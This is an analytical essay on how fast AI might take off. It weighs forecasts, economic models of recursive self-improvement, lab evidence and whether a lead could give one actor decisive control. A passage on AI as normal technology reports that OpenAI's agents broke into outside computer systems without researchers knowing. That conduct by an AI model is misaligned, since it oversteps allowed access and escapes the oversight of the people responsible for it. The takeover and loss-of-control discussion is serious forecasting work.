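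Two months later, he put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% in September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that he had low confidence in the data behind this estimate. He based it partly on mathematics, where he judged that AI had brought more progress in October than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power.

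Christiano's estimates of the danger depend on what people do. In his November lectures, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would create a roughly 50% chance of a takeover. He hoped the probability was much lower, because companies won't take the fastest route, but he still called the risk over the next three years high. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He describes all these figures as subjective opinions.

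Christiano still describes takeoff as a feedback loop in large companies' research, with warning signs along the way, and hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's account of how it would happen. Mowshowitz says that, apart from the timing, this description is very close to what Christiano might have given in 2016.

But the new dates make Christiano's economic test much less likely to show a slow takeoff. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within the following year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. By Christiano's 2018 standard, that would be a fast takeoff even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that economic output is a poor measure of how close AI is to being dangerous. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his prediction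 would change if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of his important assumptions would have failed and he wouldn't put much stock in the prediction then.

Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists Patel and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, among others who changed their minds that month after a report from the AI evaluation group METR. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the changes, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. He also thinks many of the forecasters are catching up with evidence they should have considered months earlier. Since they were largely reacting to the same report, their revisions shouldn't count as independent evidence.

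### Does intelligence depend too much on its surroundings?

Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a November 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to his website, the idea reflects a profound misunderstanding of what intelligence is and how self-improving systems behave. Crivello quotes the essay's main premises in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can achieve, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He concluded that improving an AI's "brain" wouldn't be enough to cause an explosion.

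This is partly true. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours but couldn't have built a computer, however hard they thought about it.

The weakest premise is that the environment will remain the main limit when the brain changes. Yudkowsky made this point nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky replied that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's perspective. Chimpanzees and humans live on the same planet, and their surroundings alone don't explain why only humans build cities.

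Yudkowsky's other comparison is that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. This helps his case less because human brains hardly changed in those five centuries, which fits Chollet's claim that progress comes from a whole civilisation.

A stronger reply is that AI can build on civilisation instead of recreating it. Developers train it on much of what people have written, and then run many copies that can work together. AI is therefore more like a new research community that starts with our libraries, and such a community is much more capable than one clever brain in isolation.

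Chollet also makes an argument about bottlenecks that doesn't depend on his definition of intelligence. In the interview clip *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects it to fall short of an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, much like the weak links in the economists' models. His example is science, where the number of people and the amount of money have grown exponentially while the rate of significant discoveries has stayed roughly steady.

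This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but whether progress is "steady" depends on what we count. If each doubling of computer speed counts as one discovery, then discoveries at a constant rate make computers exponentially faster. The discoveries in the scientific record also didn't directly produce more scientists. Bottlenecks must eventually stop any explosion, but we can't tell from this argument whether that would happen before or after AI became far more capable than people.

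Chollet's scepticism about an intelligence explosion is separate from his scepticism about today's systems. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, he argued that language models would never be truly intelligent in the usual sense but that other approaches to AI might be. Someone could therefore accept his case against an explosion and still expect machines to become as intelligent as people.

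### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to have large effects but the transition to be gradual. Their definition of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

Their first premise is that a technology affects society only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around it. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* apply this to software. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to create simple apps. In the last stage, software might be extremely personalised to each user. Each step takes time, and a model that does well on tests may still make a poor product, especially if it isn't reliable.

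Their second premise is that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone much power. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and this ability also depends on tools, resources and institutions. People can also use AI to increase their own power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could surpass people at many real-world tasks as completely as it has in chess. They conclude that AI will take decades to transform society and that people can remain in control while it does.

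The first premise holds up well for hospitals and law firms, but it is weakest for AI companies, which invent the technology, make the product and are its first customers. They can use a new AI research assistant the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or persuading a cautious buyer. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce their revenue but wouldn't directly slow their research.

The gap between test results and useful work also seems to be narrowing. Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of roughly ten-hour tasks that clients had given to freelancers. According to Infobae, AI completed about 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. That is still far from reliable, and doing a freelance task isn't the same as running a business, but the tasks are closer to real products than exam questions are.

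An AI can sometimes gain power without permission. Raj mentions a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing. Companies can slow the adoption of an AI they distrust, but this doesn't limit what an AI can do by hacking. The incidents don't show that AI could overcome a government, and Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that people can use AI to defend themselves.

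*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects to inferring from this that AI will continue to resemble past technologies. The objection is right, because a process that ends in an explosion can also start slowly. The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor is that anyone who expects the early pattern to break should bear the burden of proof. Evidence from inside AI companies could meet that burden, but figures on adoption in the rest of the economy could not.

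Kapoor hasn't publicly abandoned this position. He was due to present it at a live podcast recording in January 2026. The event announcement, Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), described AI as more like electricity or the internet than a runaway superintelligence.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will then get smarter at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even exponential growth can be too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

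Thorstad's first premise is that such a claim starts out improbable and so needs strong evidence. Fast growth often stops, as it did with world population. In 1960 a famous model that extended the trend forward gave an infinite population by 2026. His second premise is that there are good reasons to expect AI's growth to slow:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
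- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.
- Progress runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

His third premise is that the leading arguments for an explosion don't overcome these reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argued that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what someone designs, using Alan Turing and an average person as his example. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns would stay high over many rounds of self-improvement. He concludes that nobody should place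 much confidence in the hypothesis.

The case for a gradual takeoff depends heavily on the claim about diminishing returns, which can be tested with some arithmetic. In Bostrom's model, the rate of progress is the effort going into AI research divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the research effort. The pace of progress then depends on how much more effort each new doubling takes.

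| Effort needed for each new doubling of intelligence | How intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| The same every time | Faster than exponentially, towards infinity at a definite date |
| Twice as much every time | Exponentially |
| Four times as much every time | In a straight line |

Bostrom based an explosive takeoff scenario on the long doubling trend in computer chips. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and would reach infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that Bostrom misread the history. Progress did become harder, since sustaining the trend took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

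Thorstad is right about the history, but the same figures weaken his argument. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period. An eighteenfold rise in effort over 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before, which is much closer to the first row of the table than to the second. If each doubling of an AI's abilities made it more than 14% better at AI research, and nothing else held it back, progress would speed up despite the diminishing returns.

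Thorstad's best response is that better hardware doesn't improve research ability by nearly that much. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But a linear gain can be larger than it sounds, since a lead of 400 rating points in chess means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. We can't infer from ratings or transistor counts how much better an AI has become at designing AI, so someone has to measure that directly.

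Thorstad also argues against a strong version of fast takeoff, in which intelligence keeps growing over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Refuting the strong version therefore wouldn't rule out a shorter acceleration, which could still be dangerous, because an AI wouldn't have to be a thousand times more intelligent than people to give its owner a dangerous lead or to escape control.

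He was still defending his scepticism in an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, a year before the advances in mathematics that alarmed Christiano.

If Thorstad is right about growth, a single dominant AI becomes less likely, because a slower takeoff would give other projects more time to compete for power and people more time to react. Thorstad thinks anyone who still expects AI to destroy or permanently disempower humanity must then explain step by step how it could, rather than assume a superintelligence would find a way.

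## Does the evidence show AI research starting to explode?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but the public evidence doesn't yet show that research could keep accelerating without more people and chips. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up further improvements by enough to sustain the acceleration. A calculation published in September 2026 estimated that this feedback was a little over half as strong as it would need to be. The inputs are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above the threshold, and later evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution is growing quickly.

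### The feedback loop

A company that finds better algorithms can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model can then do more of the work of finding better algorithms. This loop can repeat without anyone building a new chip factory, so it is the most likely route to a takeoff that lasts only months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when the loop would sustain itself. They imagined that the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed, and asked whether AI progress would still keep speeding up. The answer depends on three quantities:

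- The return to research is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.
- The capability gain is how far a model's score rises when its algorithms improve. The score here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.
- The research gain is how much more research a company gets done when its models score one point higher.

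AI progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × capability gain × research gain > 1

The product plays a similar role to the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. If it is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. Companies are adding both, so progress could be fast and even accelerate while the product is still below 1.

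Automating all AI research therefore wouldn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

### How strong is the feedback?

To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues compared two growth rates. A widely used estimate has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Across past models, a 1% increase in effective computing power has gone with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index, which makes the capability gain 6.5. The condition becomes

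1 × 6.5 × research gain > 1

so the research gain must exceed about 0.15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about the research gain, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 0.09 per point.

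If algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by about 4.5 points and research effort rises by about 50%. But with a return of 1, progress continues at the same rate only if research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. AI provides about half of the increase needed, and the company has to get the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It is the staff's own estimate, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and covers only the tasks people do, which are just part of what research needs. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day to argue that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points would put the research gain at only 0.04.

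But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the research gain over those points would be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the research gain has been rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is also a guess, and it also strongly affects the result. Published estimates range from 2.5-fold a year for the early training of the largest models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. This table shows the calculation for several of these estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

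| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed | Would 0.09 be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.18 | No |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.13 | No |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, AI research has already passed the threshold. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its research budget that represents.

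The capability gain of 6.5 is better measured, but calculating it requires assuming that improving algorithms has the same effect as adding chips. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so a company might not get the full benefit of a better algorithm until it buys more chips. AI research was most likely below the threshold in September, but so many of the inputs are uncertain that we can't be confident.

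### What would change if AI did all the research?

Chan and colleagues are more worried about an explosion, mainly because they consider what would happen after full automation. They write the speed of progress as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra labour helps more.

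Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take 17 months, and by then progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

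This doesn't contradict the September calculation, because the two describe different stages of automation. Doubling the efficiency of AI's algorithms now produces only about half a doubling of research effort, but after full automation it would produce a whole doubling. The feedback could therefore easily be too weak now and strong enough later. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the calculation when they write that AI research hasn't yet reached the threshold but is probably getting closer.

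The two papers do differ on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, which would mean that fully automated research advances at a steady rate instead of speeding up. They also count chips for experiments as part of research effort, so the return to extra researchers alone would be even lower.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, compares published estimates of r:

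| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for training language models lies entirely above it. The estimates could be too high because they come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from those chips. They could be too low because most of them leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. The estimates for language models and computer vision measure research labour by the number of people publishing papers, which could bias them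 in either direction.

The size of the new workforce is another reason for caution. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. If AI as good as an expert cost no more to run than today's models, that would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people leading AI companies employ. Economists have tested these formulas on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold for a research team that becomes thousands of times larger. Many of the new researchers might duplicate one another's work, and they couldn't speed up problems that have to be solved one step at a time.

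### Can AI improve fast enough before full automation?

Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how cheaply it does them, and it doesn't assume that AI ever automates every task. He separates the two because the standard formula lets enough weak researchers replace a brilliant one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. In his model, an explosion requires both the share and the cost to improve fast enough.

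If AI gets cheaper but can't do new kinds of work, researchers soon have to wait for the tasks that only people can do. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't get cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for getting cheaper. Both must be above 1 for AI research to explode, and the second only just is, so the cost of running AI is the more likely obstacle.

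He then ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this doesn't mean an explosion has a 49% probability. The inputs come from past AI development, and the model leaves out the chips that companies need for training and experiments. The more useful result is that the outcome depended heavily on efficiency growth, with an explosion in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

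### Chips, data and time

Automated researchers would still need to test their ideas, usually by training experimental models. If AI provided millions of extra researchers but no extra chips, many of them might have nothing to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when substitution is easy and below 1 when it isn't.

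Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. Chips had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had responded by using far more computing power per employee. But leading models had also grown, so an experiment close to the size of a leading model had become more expensive relative to staff. When they counted those large experiments instead, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

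An explosion driven by software alone is plausible if the first version is right. If the second is right, such an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as research advances that human researchers could cause one without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Their data can't show which version is right, because they had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training its main models, every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the result for large experiments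 could be badly wrong.

The answer probably depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the usual size, a company can run a thousand experiments for the price of one full-size experiment. But small experiments can be misleading. The transformer has a big advantage over older designs in large models but a much smaller one in small models, so a laboratory that tested it only at a small scale might have underestimated it. AI could reduce the need for large experiments if it kept getting better at predicting their results from small ones.

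Better models also bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips, which adds a slower feedback loop to the software one. The two loops together could accelerate progress even if neither was strong enough alone. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Local opposition to data centres could weaken the hardware loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

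Training data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly avoided this limit by letting a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. AI research suits this method because an AI can change a training program and soon see whether it runs better, while in biology it may have to wait weeks for an experiment.

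Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Ord proves that progress can't approach infinity at a definite date unless the time needed to go once round the feedback loop (the "generation time") shrinks towards zero. In one of his examples, computer speeds double after two years, then one year, then six months, and would become infinite after four years. But if no round could take less than three months, speeds would settle into doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year. Training time therefore rules out the most extreme mathematical explosions but still allows a takeoff that most people would call fast. Companies can also shorten the rounds by improving a model several times between major training runs.

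### Faster progress on some tasks

AI may speed up only some parts of AI research. The other parts would then limit overall progress, and the acceleration could end early. If a company spends equal amounts on two processes needed to train a model, making one of them free would only double the efficiency of training. A temporary acceleration like this, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted.

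Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making an existing model cheaper to run. Designing a new kind of model is harder to automate, because the researcher may not know whether the design is better until after an expensive training run.

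In July 2026, METR (2026) published a way to measure how well AI does this kind of optimisation. It compares what AI and people must spend to get the same improvement. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports the results. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend per attempt. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and AI was better value than people only on small budgets, of $3,300 at most. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that METR could distinguish from chance.

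This was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since then. But the test still shows how AI can run into diminishing returns, even on a task that computers can check automatically.

Acceleration could also be limited to what Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities, the skills an AI needs to improve algorithms. An AI could become superhuman at programming, mathematics and training other AIs without getting much better at running a company or managing a laboratory. Its scores on technical tests would rise sharply while the economy barely changed. But the acceleration might spread if a narrow AI discovered an algorithm that let other AIs learn new jobs from very few examples.

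### What AI companies have reported

METR pointed out in July that companies tend to report their successes, so we should expect their announcements to exaggerate AI's contribution. Test scores improve only after a better model exists, so we should expect an acceleration to show up in them late.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026 is the clearest sign of rapid automation. To calculate it, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. Even if the figure is accurate, it implies a smaller speed-up than its rapid rise suggests. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time they saved on the rest, they would get about 35% more done. AI also helps with work that people still lead, so the total effect could be larger.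 Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the rating for each, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

In November, METR published a much more detailed investigation of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. It found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year.

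METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI is making AI research faster, partly because METR's staff had expected a smaller effect. METR interviewed about 15 people and saw internal records that no outsider had seen. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The finding also covers "well-specified tasks", where we would expect AI to improve first.

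Doubling the rate of progress is very different from an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which would compress years of progress into months. The doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because Anthropic was spending more on running AI agents at the same time. According to METR, AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, and there were only early signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

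People can also accelerate AI progress without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies were also giving models more computing power for reasoning and training them more heavily by trial and error. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR likewise thought causes other than AI played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

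By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress hadn't sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited extra computing power and investment in the organisation. This is evidence that a company can automate most of its programming without making its research much faster.

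About a month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview covered by The News International that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing newer models, or using the term broadly to include any help from AI. The remark came without figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the October report.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test scores make AI look more capable at real research than it is. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the real tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's tests suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. An earlier METR study found a similar gap in programming, where project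 maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular test's automatic checks. These findings are a good reason to distrust forecasts that only extend a past trend. But they don't show that progress has stopped, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

The most dramatic figure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Its "loss" measures how poorly it predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that the company's models had a loss on its own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss has since fallen below 0.8, and OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at about 0.76.

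METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* calculates that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. From the usual relationship between computing power and loss, we would expect the decline to slow.

That is strong evidence of a sudden improvement in pretraining, but it doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, mostly through better training after pretraining, which loss doesn't capture. The small change in loss over that period makes the recent change look faster by comparison. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. The company tested the models on a small amount of data, and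 after GPT-4 it changed how its models divide text into tokens.

OpenAI mainly credits the improvement to long-term research and spending on computing power. It says automation played a smaller part, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Like Christiano, the company thinks machine learning could see advances similar to those in mathematics, with an "avalanche" of pretraining discoveries possible as early as 2027.

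### What companies would need to publish

Better forecasts will depend mostly on data that only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Tadepalli all ask for more of it, and these are the most useful items:

| What companies could publish | What it would help us learn |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How quickly algorithms are improving |
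| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers | How quickly research effort is growing, and so the return to research |
| The cost of running each new model at a fixed level of performance | How quickly the AI workforce could grow on the same chips |
| Trials in which some research teams get a stronger model than others | How much research a more capable model adds |
| Trials that vary the number of researchers and the amount of computing power | Whether a shortage of experiments would stop an explosion |
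| The effect of the same algorithm on small and large models | Whether small experiments can replace large ones |
| The share of each kind of technical advance that AI produced | Whether AI is speeding up all of AI research or only the easy parts |
| The length of major training runs | How short each round of improvement could be |

Randomised trials would require a company to hold back some of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective but would give at least some idea of which input was scarcer.

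Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this kind of information in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what companies must report. Much of the data already exists. Anthropic gave METR records of its algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. OpenAI published its loss figures knowing that they would help competitors.

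## Would one company or state end up in control?

Whether a fast takeoff would put one company or state in control depends on how far ahead the leader is and what it can do before others catch up. If ten companies went through the takeoff in the same month, none would rule the others. In 2026 the leading American companies keep overtaking one another, and the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind. A half-year lead is much too small for world domination at today's pace of progress, but it could be enough during a fast takeoff.

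### How a lead could become control

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how far the first project would be ahead of the second. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary written for an online reading group, reports his estimate that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead. A rival one year behind stays close if the takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts weeks, the leader may finish before the rival starts. If progress is fastest near the end, even a rival that has begun its own takeoff could be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

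A big enough gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. The leader can then form a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up, especially in technologies that threaten its security. Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever, although widespread encryption could make some kinds of singleton harder to establish.

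A company or state with this advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. One of Grace's readers thought it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom expects a superintelligent AI to be more willing than a human group to use a decisive advantage, partly because people are reluctant to gamble when they could lose everything.

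In a dissent for the same reading group, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that a project could take over by outmatching the world's armies, which are only a small part of the world economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than those armies. He also thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs.

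Christiano's 2014 estimate depends on the team's budget, and budgets have grown greatly since then. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need to become only about 100 times more productive. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, or roughly $150 billion each, mostly in AI infrastructure. A hundredfold increase in productivity would still be extraordinary, but it is much easier to imagine than the increase Christiano considered.

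### What is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and their AI's capability doubles at a steady rate. The leader's advantage is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Time for capability to double | Advantage with a six-month lead | Advantage with a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
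| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

A leading company's advantage depends as much on how quickly rivals copy its advances as on how quickly AI improves. If capability doubles every year, a company with a six-month lead is about 40% more capable than its nearest rival, and one failed training run could put it behind. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. But if the rival learns to copy each advance within two months, the leader is only four times as capable.

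The advantage may also be temporary. If progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later, so the leader has to make its advantage permanent before then. Being 64 times better at research doesn't make a company 64 times more powerful either, since it still needs factories, energy and people's cooperation.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used similar reasoning to argue that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He thought a great power with a thirty-year lead in that era could have conquered the world. With the speedup, the equivalent lead would be about four months to three years. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would get that far ahead.

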